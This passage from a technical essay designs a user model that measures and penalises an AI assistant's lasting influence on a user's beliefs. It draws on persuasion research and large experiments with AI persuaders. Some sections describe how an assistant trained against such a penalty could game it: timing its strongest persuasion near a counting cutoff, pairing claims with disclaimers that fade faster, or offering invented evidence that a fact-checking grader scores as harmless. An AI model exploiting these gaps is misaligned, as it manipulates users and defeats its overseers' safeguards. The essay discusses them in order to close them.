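| Logarithmic | 1 − 0.26 × ln(t + 1) | 6 days | 1% | 105 |
| Power | (t + 1)^(−0.616) | 2 days | 10% | 100 |
| Weibull | e^(−0.494√t) | 2 days | 4% | 73 |

The last two curves fit slightly better, but the data don't really distinguish among the four. Hill and colleagues summarize the half-life as about four days, although the fitted curves give half-lives from two to ten days. A builder who copies a published half-life should therefore also copy the curve it came from. In races for governor and Congress in 2006, the best-fitting curve has a half-life of about one day.

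The next table lists the share of each initial effect that remained. It includes two experiments from 2021 in which political scientists showed people articles or video clips from Fox News or MSNBC about breaking up large technology companies.

| Message | Delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Five opinion pieces, online workers | 10 and 30 days | about 50% |
| Flat-tax piece, online workers | 10 days | 80% (Republicans), 58% (Democrats) |
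| Flat-tax piece, policy professionals | 10 days | less than 50% |
| Texas television advertisements | over a week after they ended | none detected |
| Presidential advertisements, two best curves | 6 weeks | 4 to 10% |
| Partisan video clips | about a week | 47% (MSNBC), 37% (Fox, not significant) |
| Partisan articles | about a week | 141% (MSNBC), about 0% (Fox) |

Each share is one noisy estimate divided by another, so the last row doesn't show that one article grew stronger while the other stopped working. The MSNBC article raised the number of companies people wanted to break up by 0.17 at first and 0.24 a week later, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

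Coppock estimates that, on average, between a third and a half of the initial change remained after ten days in his own experiments. For an assistant that explains things at length to someone who asked, this is a better starting point than the advertising figures. A builder could set r between 0.33 and 0.5, with h = 2 days. The value of h is a guess, because participants in the opinion-piece study weren't surveyed between the first day and the tenth, but it has little effect on the result. With r = 0.5, raising h from 1 day to 3 increases the 60-day total only from 307 to 322. Changes after day 30 matter much more, because the experiment didn't cover those days and they contribute nearly half of the total, which is 314 when h = 2.

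The builder also has to avoid counting the same fading twice. Advertising may lose its effect partly because the other side answers it. If the user model already simulates the articles that pull Ines back, a fade rate based on the measured decline counts some of that pull again. The same problem arises if the updating rule gives prior beliefs a weight below 1, because old evidence then already counts for less with each new message.

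### Repeated messages

Ines talks to the assistant every few days, so each new shift in her attitude starts before the last has faded. Suppose she has 14 conversations, one every three days, and each moves her by 2 points. Just after the last one, she would be 3.1 points from her baseline if shifts fade exponentially with a half-life of 2 days, and 10.1 points from it if the half-life is 10 days. If half of every shift is permanent and the other half fades with a half-life of 2 days, she would be 15.5 points away, and further conversations would keep moving her farther.

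Hill and colleagues ran a similar simulation for advertising, in which one candidate runs two advertisements a day for six weeks and the other runs one. In a presidential race, the final week's advertisements add 1.9 points to the first candidate's support, and those of the previous five weeks add 2.1. In the lower races, the figures are 4.9 and 0.03. As in the presidential race, a small lasting effect can matter as much as a large temporary one if the messages continue.

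Both calculations assume that a later message has the same effect as an earlier one, which is hard to test directly. The political scientists who studied partisan media tried in 2017 by giving people one article about legalizing marijuana and then another a week later. Each week had three kinds of article, which made nine combinations, and no more than 148 people received any one combination. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.97 to 5.65 times the effect of one.

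They then calculated how many people a better experiment would need. Even if the second Fox article added as much as the first, the experiment would need 36,439 people with all nine combinations, or 12,146 with only the three essential ones. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so if the second article added half as much, the experiment would need about four times as many.

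A developer with millions of users could recruit that many, but few academics can. Until someone does, the builder should run the model twice, once assuming that every message on a subject has the same effect and once assuming that each adds half as much as the one before. If half of each shift remains, Ines ends up 15.5 points from her baseline after 14 conversations under the first assumption and about 2 points under the second.

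### Does careful thought make a change last?

If attitudes formed through thought last longer, as Petty and Cacioppo claim, the builder would have a reason to tie r to elaboration. Hill and colleagues review the evidence and find it limited. A 1995 review by Petty and two colleagues supported the claim, but it covered few studies, some of which had validity problems. In a later experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman on attitudes to urban growth, most of the effect of strong arguments had disappeared after 21 days, except among the few people who scored highest on need for cognition.

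A related idea is that people keep a running tally, adjusting their overall opinion as each message arrives and forgetting the details. Milton Lodge and colleagues found support for this in experiments where people read all of a candidate's positions in one sitting. But when Dona-Gene Mitchell spread the positions over several weeks, the latest one dominated people's evaluations. Her design is closer to how people use an assistant they consult every few days.

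Advertisements had larger but briefer effects in lower-level races than in the presidential one. This fits the theory only if voters thought less about the lower-level races. Hill and colleagues suggest that they did, but inferred this from the type of election and didn't measure how much voters thought.

The flat-tax article doesn't settle the question either. Policy professionals kept less of its effect than online workers did, which seems to count against the theory if professionals think harder about tax. However, the *Errata* shows that the professionals spent 46 seconds less on the article, and their initial change in attitude was small and uncertain.

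Elaboration therefore shouldn't have its own decay parameter. The builder can allow for its possible effect on how fast changes fade by varying r, which is worth doing anyway. The developer can estimate r for the assistant's own users by asking them again a month later.

### The sleeper effect

In the sleeper effect, a message from a discredited source becomes more persuasive over time. The usual explanation is that people stop connecting the message with the reason to doubt it. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín's 2004 meta-analysis found this increase when both the message and the reason for doubt had a strong initial effect. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt after the message.

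Those conditions could easily arise with an assistant. Suppose it describes an impressive fasting trial to Ines, then adds that a supplement company paid for it. The description moves her attitude up 6 points and the disclosure moves it down 5. If the first effect has a half-life of 30 days and the second a half-life of 5, her attitude is 1 point above its baseline initially, 3.5 points above after ten days and 2.9 after thirty. The total shift over 60 days is 159 point-days. Applying the 30-day half-life to the net shift of 1 point would give 32.

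These half-lives are invented, and the meta-analysis supports the conditions for the effect better than any particular rate. The central model should therefore leave the effect out. The builder should still run a sensitivity test in which the discount for a bad source fades faster than the message's effect, because otherwise an assistant could learn to make strong claims and attach disclaimers that soon stop working. The builder should add a permanent parameter only if a large preregistered experiment with similar disclaimers finds that people's attitudes move further from those of an untreated control group between one follow-up and the next.

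### What the wrong rate teaches an assistant

Suppose two replies would each earn 0.20 more approval from Ines than a neutral one, and each would move her by 10 points. The first is a cheerful anecdote whose effect fades with a half-life of 2 days, for a total of 29 point-days. The second is a selective account of the research, and half of its effect remains, for a total of 314 point-days. With a penalty of 0.001 per point-day, the anecdote scores 0.17 above the neutral reply and the selective account scores 0.11 below it.

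If every shift is modeled as fading with a half-life of 2 days, both replies come out 0.17 ahead, and the assistant learns that lasting influence carries almost no penalty. If half of every shift is modeled as remaining, both come out 0.11 behind, and the assistant gives up harmless enthusiasm to avoid a change that would have faded by the end of the week. Adjusting the weight of the penalty can't correct both errors.

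The builder could vary r by kind of reply, but the evidence for doing so is weak. The suggestion that information lasts while priming fades is only a guess about one set of articles. Setting r on that basis would also make the penalty largest for replies that inform people, including one that tells Ines accurately what the trials found.

Short-lived effects aren't always harmless, either. Hill and colleagues compared advertising with votes in 2000 and found that an advertisement shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect as one shown in the preceding six weeks. A shift that lasts two days is long enough for Ines to pay for a year's subscription. Such a shift adds little to a sum over 60 days, so the developer may need a separate limit on how large a shift can be when the assistant detects that she is about to make a decision.

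A fixed end date can create a loophole. If the developer stops counting shifts on day 60, a lasting 10-point shift counts as 314 point-days when it occurs on the first day but only 37 when it occurs on day 55, so an assistant could save its strongest persuasion for the end. Counting every shift for 60 days from the day it occurs removes that advantage.

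## Grading the effects by how well they have replicated

A user model for Ines could by now contain a dozen constants, some much better supported than others. An assistant trained with a penalty gains most from the kinds of influence that the user model underestimates, so the builder needs to know which constants are likely to be wrong.

### The grading procedure

The builder can ask five questions about each effect, in this order:

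1. Does the direction replicate? The best evidence is a multi-lab replication or several large experiments by independent teams. If they find nothing, the builder leaves the effect out. If the result depends on the protocol, the effect can be a bound at most.
2. Is the size known after correction for bias? If the only estimate comes from an original study, the builder shrinks it and again uses the effect as a bound at most.
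3. Is the shape over repeated exposure known? If not, the builder has to try several assumptions about the twentieth message.
4. How large is the heterogeneity? It determines how wide the interval should be, so an effect with unknown heterogeneity can't have a proper interval.
5. Has anyone seen the effect outside the laboratory? If not, any number is provisional until the developer has tested it on the assistant's own users.

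The order saves work, because there is no point in fitting a curve to an effect that may not exist. The answers lead to one of four verdicts:

- *Use as a number with an interval.* The effect goes into the central prediction, and the builder also runs the model with the values at both ends of the interval.
- *Use as a bound.* The central prediction leaves the effect out or holds it constant, and the builder varies it between its lowest and highest plausible values when setting the penalty.
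- *Use only as a qualitative check.* The effect has no constant in the equations, but the builder checks whether an assistant could exploit its absence.
- *Leave out.* The effect gets neither a term nor a test.

An effect can get different verdicts for different uses, as mere exposure does for unfamiliar apps and familiar topics.

### How often published findings replicate

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They drew the papers at random but could attempt a replication only when a suitable team was available. Most replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size.

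About half of the replications succeeded, meaning they found a statistically significant result in the original direction. The success rate was 49 per cent when counted by paper and 55 per cent when counted by claim. For psychology papers it was also 49 per cent. For about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The replication rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions and found rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The most generous definition pools the original data with the new data, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest, which only 29 per cent of the papers met, requires the original estimate to fall within the replication's confidence interval. This is the most relevant definition for a builder who wants to copy an effect size from a paper.

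The effects were also much smaller than in the original papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 overall and from 0.29 to 0.11 in psychology. For an experiment with two equal groups, the psychology figures correspond to a fall in d from about 0.61 to 0.22. Some decline was to be expected because the replicators chose only positive results, which are more likely than others to be overestimates.

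Multi-lab projects in social psychology have an even worse record. *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Bushman and Tice, 2023) summarizes a review of 36 such projects, each devoted to a single finding. Only four found a significant effect in the original direction when data from all the laboratories were pooled, and only one found an effect as large as the original. Another 27 failed completely. The 36 findings weren't chosen at random, so the 11 per cent success rate isn't a good estimate of the chance that a typical finding is true.

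Baumeister and colleagues suspect that the projects are biased towards failure. Someone testing a new theory needs a significant result to publish, and so takes care that participants understand the task and become absorbed in it. A laboratory that contributes a small part of a large project can often publish whatever it finds, and may do the work more casually. Many projects discarded 20 to 40 per cent of their participants, often because they had failed attention checks. Quite a few reported that their manipulation had not worked, and an experiment can't test the effects of sadness if it doesn't make anyone sad.

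A builder should therefore check that the manipulation worked before lowering an effect's grade. But this argument doesn't justify using the original effect sizes, since Baumeister and colleagues accept that publication bias inflates them. If an effect appears only when an experimenter has worked hard to engage people, its size for Ines is also unclear, because she may be absorbed in one conversation and skim the next.

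A successful replication doesn't prove the original explanation, either. Tyner and colleagues note that an original study and its replication can share the same design flaw. The classic signs of motivated reasoning, for example, replicate easily, but a Bayesian with different prior beliefs would show them too. The first question in the procedure is therefore about the effect, not its cause. A builder who wants to include the cause as a term in the model needs an experiment that isolates it.

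### Shrinking an effect that nobody has repeated

Many effects that a builder might want to use have not been tested in a large replication. Suppose a 2012 experiment with 80 students found that people liked a product more if the adviser had first asked about their day, with d = 0.60. An assistant could easily learn to do this. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the published effect is 12 points.

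The results of Tyner and colleagues suggest multiplying an original effect by 0.4, the ratio of the median replication effect to the median original effect (0.10/0.25). For psychology alone, the ratio is 0.38. Using 0.4 reduces the adviser's effect to d = 0.24, or about 5 points. The replication effect was smaller than the original in 80 per cent of papers, so the original 12 points can serve as an upper bound. The lower bound should be zero, because about half of such effects do not replicate.

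The factor of 0.4 is a ratio of two medians. Some individual effects disappear when replicated, and others hardly change. The rank correlation between original and replication effects was only 0.43, so a large published effect does not reliably indicate a large real one.

The correction is also too mild for small studies with very large effects. In the 1983 experiment on need for cognition, strong arguments scored about 2.4 standard deviations above weak ones, averaged over the two groups of students. Applying the factor gives a predicted replication effect of 0.96, but Many Labs 3 found 0.37. If a study has only ten or twenty people per group, the builder would do better to ignore its estimate and start from 0.22, the typical replication effect in psychology.

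The correction is probably too severe for research based on existing records. When the replicators used existing datasets, the median correlation fell only from 0.13 to 0.10, which suggests a factor of about 0.8. The builder also shouldn't apply the correction to an average already corrected for small-study effects, because that would correct for much the same bias twice and turn the 0.37 for illusory truth into 0.15.

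### An interval for a new setting

It is tempting to enter the corrected average for illusory truth, g = 0.37, in the user model and to use the ends of its confidence interval, 0.30 and 0.44, as the low and high values. But that interval is only about the average of past settings. The builder needs a prediction interval, which is the range where the true effect in a new setting would probably lie:

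prediction interval = mean ± 1.96 × √(variance of the true effects + standard error²)

In their supplement, Ye and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a variance of 0.095 within studies and 0.166 between studies, or 0.261 in total. The standard error of the mean is 0.036, which adds almost nothing to that variance. The square root of the total is 0.51, so the interval is 0.37 ± 1.00, or about −0.6 to 1.4.

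This calculation combines the corrected mean with the variance from the uncorrected model. For the corrected model, Ye and colleagues report variances of 0.071 and 0.131, which total 0.202 and give an interval from −0.5 to 1.25. This interval is still more than twelve times as wide as the confidence interval.

Both variances also include differences between experiments with and without cues about whether a statement is true. The average effect was 0.43 without a cue. Across all kinds of cue, it was 0.70 when the cue marked a statement as true and −0.18 when the cue marked it as false. A builder who knows the assistant gives no such cues shouldn't count these differences as uncertainty.

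The features that Ye and colleagues recorded for each experiment, such as these cues and the type of statement, together explain about 37 per cent of the variance between studies. Removing that share leaves a total variance of about 0.154. For a setting without cues, the interval then runs from −0.34 to 1.20. The real range may be narrower still, because part of the remaining variance could come from how effect sizes are calculated. Ye and colleagues had to fill in a missing standard deviation for 136 of the 366 effects.

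The builder has to convert the prediction interval to log-odds before using it. In the repetition term, the builder assumes that one earlier encounter adds F₁ = 0.32 on average. If F₁ varies between settings in proportion to g, it lies between −0.25 and 0.89. Suppose Ines started with a belief of 0.30 and has come across the claim four times, most recently yesterday. The builder would predict a belief between 0.38 and 0.41 using the confidence interval, but between 0.23 and 0.58 using the prediction interval.

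The negative values depend on the assumption that effects follow a bell curve. A builder who sees no reason for repetition to lower belief in this setting can cut the range off at zero. The upper end matters more, because it shows how much influence the penalty could fail to count. If F₁ is 0.89 for this assistant, the model underestimates the effect of repetition in log-odds by a factor of 2.8 for the average user, and adding more users won't reduce the error.

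The confidence interval is also the wrong input because more experiments on trivia statements would narrow it without making the effect in the assistant's setting any more predictable. Only an experiment with the assistant's own users could do that. A builder who ignores the variation between settings can also get the average penalty wrong. If the penalty grows with the square of the shift, using only the mean effect of 0.43 underestimates the average penalty by about 45 per cent.

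### Cognitive dissonance

The direction of the illusory truth effect is well established, but its size is uncertain. For cognitive dissonance, even the direction is less well established. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs or actions are inconsistent, and that they try to relieve it, often by changing an attitude.

A builder might use this theory when an assistant gets users to do things. Suppose Ines still has doubts about fasting, and the assistant asks whether she would like to draft a post in favour of it. According to the theory, arguing for something she doubts causes discomfort, which she can relieve by coming to like fasting more. If the assistant had told her to write the post, she could blame the assistant instead. The builder's model would therefore predict a larger shift when users feel free to refuse. A penalty based on that model would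 favour an assistant that gives orders over one that asks.

Psychologists usually test this prediction with the induced-compliance paradigm. They get students to write an essay for a position the students oppose, and either stress that writing it is voluntary or just tell them to do it. In an experiment that Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper published in 1983, students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote in favour of one. Those who had a choice changed their attitudes far more than those who did not (d = 2.40, with ten students in each group).

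*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment based on this one. After reviewers approved the design, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, 3,822 of whom were included in the analysis. Most of the students who argued against their own views wrote in favor of higher tuition fees. A third group chose to write a neutral essay.

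| Group | Attitude after the essay, 1 to 9 | Change since the first survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against own view, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued against own view, told to write | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote a neutral essay, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Choice made no detectable difference. Its effect on the final attitude was d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The upper ends of the intervals for the final attitude and for the change correspond to only 1 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. The results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

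Students in the free-choice group felt freer to decline than students who were told to write the essay (6.50 versus 4.44 on a 9-point scale), so the manipulation did not fail outright. But Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argued that 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, and that if students who were told to write the essay still felt moderately free, they might have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that people in the low-choice condition of nine earlier studies felt even freer, and researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory.

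Pauer, Linner and Erb reanalysed the data by how free each student felt instead of by assigned group. Among students who argued against their own view, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues answer that this is only a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel pressured by the task and be unlikely to change their mind. Random assignment rules out that explanation for the main comparison but not for the reanalysis.

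Critics also suggested that the short unrelated task before the essay might have weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people have nearly always just been doing something else, so an effect this fragile would disappear in most natural situations. This reply is the most relevant to a user model, because Ines may have been answering emails a minute before she opened the chat.

The earlier studies do little to outweigh the new result. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 previous studies that used the essay task. These averaged about 17 people per condition, and none was preregistered. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and the largest of the 104 had 70. Two meta-analyses of the paradigm averaged small studies and estimated d at 0.81 and 0.51, far from the result of the new, large study.

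Sleegers and colleagues tested only one paradigm, so they don't claim to have disproved the theory. A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription, fraternity hazing and failed prophecies. Such evidence could bear on whether dissonance exists, but a builder can't use it to estimate how much one chat message changes an attitude.

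In the replication, students who argued against their own view became more favourable to the position they argued for than students who wrote a neutral essay. The gap was 0.46 points in final attitude and 0.53 in attitude change, or about 6 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. Little and Nunnari's experiment suggested that arguing for an assigned side shifts a person by 4 to 6 points, so the two experiments roughly agree, even though they used different subjects and comparisons.

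The replication doesn't show why writing the essay had this effect. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the others, as the theory predicts. But within the free-choice group, those who felt the most conflict were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort caused the change. Students may have thought of reasons they hadn't considered before while writing the essay. The builder can keep the term for arguing without adding anything for choice or discomfort.

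### The grades

The table applies the procedure to each effect. The values for Bayesian updating are inference slopes, which apply when the builder grades the evidence separately. For an ordinary persuasive article, the builder can instead add 0.2 to 0.3 to the log-odds.

| Effect | Verdict | Value to enter | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Number with an interval | Slope of 0.53, from 0.25 to 1.23 | In the sequential card experiments, all the estimates of the slope are positive |
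| Elaboration | Bound | Weights from 0.3 to 1 on arguments and cues | Many Labs 3 found no interaction with need for cognition, but the nine-site study did |
| Motivated reasoning | Bound | Multiply by 1.75 for welcome messages and 0.5 for unwelcome ones | The pattern appeared in hostile settings, but prior beliefs and trust explain most of the classic evidence |
| Backfire | Leave out | None | It appeared in only one of 36 versions of the best-known experiment |
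| Illusory truth | Number with an interval | F₁ of 0.32, from 0 to 0.89 | The average survives correction for bias, but the effect varies widely between settings |
| Mere exposure | Bound for unfamiliar names and products, otherwise leave out | 0 to 7.5 points out of 100 | Large online experiments found an effect of only 1 or 2 points |
| Sleeper effect | Qualitative check | None; test disclaimers that fade faster than the claims they qualify | A meta-analysis found conditions for the effect but no dependable rate |
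| Cognitive dissonance | Leave out | None for choice; keep the term for arguing | Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference in the multi-lab replication |

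## Checking the model against experiments with AI persuaders

Most of the constants in the user model come from experiments that used card games, trivia statements and short texts by human authors, but Ines is talking with a machine that can answer each of her objections in seconds. Since 2024, researchers have run large randomized experiments in which an AI system tries to change someone's mind. A builder can use the results to find out which constants carry over to conversations like hers.

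### Predict first, then refit

The check has four steps:

1. Fix every constant at the value from the human studies, with its interval.
2. Run the model on the design of an AI experiment, with the same starting opinions, number of messages and follow-up dates, and write down the prediction.
3. Compare the prediction with the result. The builder should decide beforehand how large a miss matters, for example one that would change which of two replies the penalty favours.
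4. Refit only the constant that failed, then test the new value on an experiment that played no part in the refitting.

Refitting all the model's constants at once would be easier but would show little about whether the model is right. The model has about a dozen constants and an experiment yields only a handful of averages, so some combination of constants will match almost any result. If people's attitudes change twice as much as predicted, the cause could be a steeper inference slope, more trust in the source or more evidence per message. These explanations predict the same result for one conversation but different results by the twentieth. The most useful experiments therefore change one feature of the conversation at a time.

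### From an article to a conversation

A persuasive article typically moves opinion by about 5 points out of 100, so a builder who treats a conversation as one article would predict the same shift from an AI persuader. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

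Some participants instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The messages moved them by about 7 points, close to the prediction, while conversations with the same models moved people by about 10. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, had also found that AI-written messages can change attitudes to policies without any conversation.

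Testing whether the larger effect comes from conversation or from AI requires human persuaders in the same chat window. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with short videos of human advocates, so the speaker, medium and length all change together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having 6,923 participants type to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

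| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The prediction of 5 points is right for an ordinary person, but the AI's effect was almost three times as large. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's replies, its fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

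This suggests that constants from human studies carry over to AI persuaders if they are applied per claim rather than per conversation. The builder needs to count the claims in each reply but doesn't need a special term for AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the limit changed the length, delay and number of claims at the same time, and the adjustment for claims relies on correlations.

### Testing the correction on other subjects

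For someone near the middle of the scale, a shift of 5 points is about 0.20 in log-odds and a shift of 14 points is about 0.57. If the builder raises the effect of a full conversation to 0.57 and tests the model on conspiracy theories, the model predicts a fall of 11 points for a believer who starts at 0.80, instead of the 3 points predicted with the old value.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a control group discussed a neutral subject with the AI. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and by 12.3 in the other. The model's corrected value is a little below these results but much closer to them than the original value.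 The AI's instructions included each participant's reasons, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

The correction fails for American presidential candidates. Before the 2024 election, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 people talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by only 2 to 3 points. An article on Brewminate reports shifts of about 10 points in similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland. Voters there presumably knew the party leaders too, so the fact that Americans had already heard most of what could be said about both candidates may not explain the smaller shift. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift.

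No single multiplier fits all these subjects. Few people have fixed views on a claim like the one about fasting, so 0.57 is a reasonable value for a long, one-sided conversation about it. The builder should also run the model with 0.10, roughly the effect for presidential candidates.

### More evidence and better evidence

Bayesian updating predicts that more evidence moves people further and that strong evidence moves them further than weak evidence.

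The prediction about quantity holds. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Instructions to supply facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points.

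In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 25 more claims per conversation than the restricted one, so a straight line with that slope predicts that it would move people 7.5 points further. The actual difference was 4.2 points. A curve on which each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points would match this result. In the 2025 data, the average condition had 5.6 claims and the most persuasive ones had 22.1. The curve predicts a gap of 5.1 points between them and the straight line predicts 5.0, while the observed gap was 6.5. The builder should use the curve because it fits the 2026 result better and does about as well on the 2025 data. The curve also makes sense in Bayesian terms, since later claims for a policy usually overlap with earlier ones and so add less evidence.

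The results for quality were different. Across conditions in the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims 75 per cent. Participants hardly noticed falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that it had lied or made things up was 0.05.

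Falsehoods don't seem to be especially persuasive. When researchers in the 2025 study told a model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But the settings that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate. About 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16 per cent on average.

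These results are consistent with Bayes' rule, because a reader who can't check a claim has to give the same likelihood ratio to a true claim and an equally plausible false one. But they aren't evidence that people update soundly, since someone who believes a persuasive falsehood has moved away from the truth.

The experiments do rule out basing the model's likelihood ratios on a fact-check of each claim. Suppose the assistant describes to Ines a fasting trial that never took place. A grader who looks for the trial and finds nothing will give it a likelihood ratio of 1, and the model will predict no shift. Ines can't tell it from a real trial with a likelihood ratio of 3, so with an inference slope of 0.53 her belief goes from 0.30 to 0.43. The grader must rate each claim as it appears to the user and record its accuracy separately. Otherwise the penalty would be zero for invented evidence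 and positive for real evidence.

The conspiracy study is only weak evidence that truth has an advantage. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true, and the AI did not reduce belief when the conspiracy a participant named was real. But only about 26 participants named a real one, and the interval for the effect ran from −39 to 52 points. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which Costello and others report that language models can convince people to *believe* conspiracy theories.

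### Depth of thought and cues

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that cues matter most when people think little about a message. Participants in these experiments had to read and answer several messages, so a label on the source should have had little effect.

The label did have little effect in the experiment with 955 people reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked whether participants thought the messages came from a person or an AI. But the model also predicts that the label should matter more for distracted users, and nobody has repeated the comparison with them.

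In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people with misconceptions about economics discussed them with ChatGPT for three rounds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. The user model can represent this with its trust variable, which evidently falls when the source seems partisan but doesn't fall by much when the source is an AI.

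In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) designed interactive messages to make people elaborate, or think more about the issue, but did not find them clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger 2025 study found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static message. It isn't clear that elaboration was the reason, since a nine-minute conversation can also contain far more information than a 200-word message.

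The effect of the number of claims is equally ambiguous. It fits both Bayesian updating and the central route to persuasion. It could even be a peripheral effect, because a long list of claims may look like a strong case to a reader who doesn't read them closely. Hackenburg and colleagues list this possibility and two others, that each claim adds a little and that more claims raise the chance that one of them suits the reader. They can't distinguish among the three with their data.

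Costello and colleagues take the durability of their effect as a sign of the central route. But in the 2026 study, the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments, and its effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'. A better test would vary the number and strength of the claims and distract half of the participants. If the number of claims works as a cue, adding weak claims should increase persuasion most among the distracted participants. For now, the AI experiments give the builder no reason to replace the bound on elaboration with a number.

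In the 2025 study, personalization added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point, although making a message more relevant to people might also be expected to make them think harder. This is reassuring about demographic targeting, but the study did not test an assistant that remembers six weeks of conversations.

### Effects on opponents

Motivated reasoning predicts weak or reversed effects on people who oppose the AI's position. With the filter from the sensitivity test, these people should move half as far as usual.

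In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that voters also responded more to a chatbot that supported the candidate they opposed. In the 2026 study, 48 per cent of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI.

These results also count against a choice in the basic updating rule, which was to add the same number of points to everyone's attitude until someone found an attitude for which averaging works better. Suppose the average participant starts at 55 and the average opponent at 25. If the average participant moves 9.4 points, the rules make these predictions for the opponent:

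| Rule | Predicted shift for the opponent |
|---|---|
| Same addition in log-odds | 8.0 |
| Same number of points | 9.4 |
| Same fraction of the distance to 100 | 15.7 |

The observed shift of 15.2 favours averaging, although the starting points are invented and some supporters may have been too near the top of the scale to move, which would lower the average shift. The builder still has reason to use averaging for attitudes when an AI argues one side of an issue at length, and to keep the additive rule for short articles until a similar test on articles favours averaging.

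A weaker form of resistance did appear in the conspiracy study. Among people who said their theory was extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by only 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), about 40 per cent of the typical effect. That proportion is close to the filter's multiplier of 0.5, but firmer prior beliefs could explain the smaller drop just as well as a motive could.

Costello and colleagues argue that their results challenge theories that people believe in conspiracies to satisfy psychological needs. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies such beliefs, disagrees in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, arguing that the needs remain and that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. In the first study, only 27 per cent of participants who argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. Both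 sides can be right about the data, since a belief can respond to evidence and still serve a need. The experiments rule out a model in which motives make evidence useless, but the builder can keep the filter as a bound for users with something at stake.

The chatbots in the voter study also had instructions to be respectful. The filter came from hostile articles, and none of these experiments tested an AI that insults people.

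### From one conversation to six weeks

In the user model, between a third and a half of each attitude shift lasts. This prediction holds at one month, when people in the 2025 study kept 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect and American voters kept about a third. It is too low for conspiracy beliefs, which showed no detectable return towards their original level after two months.

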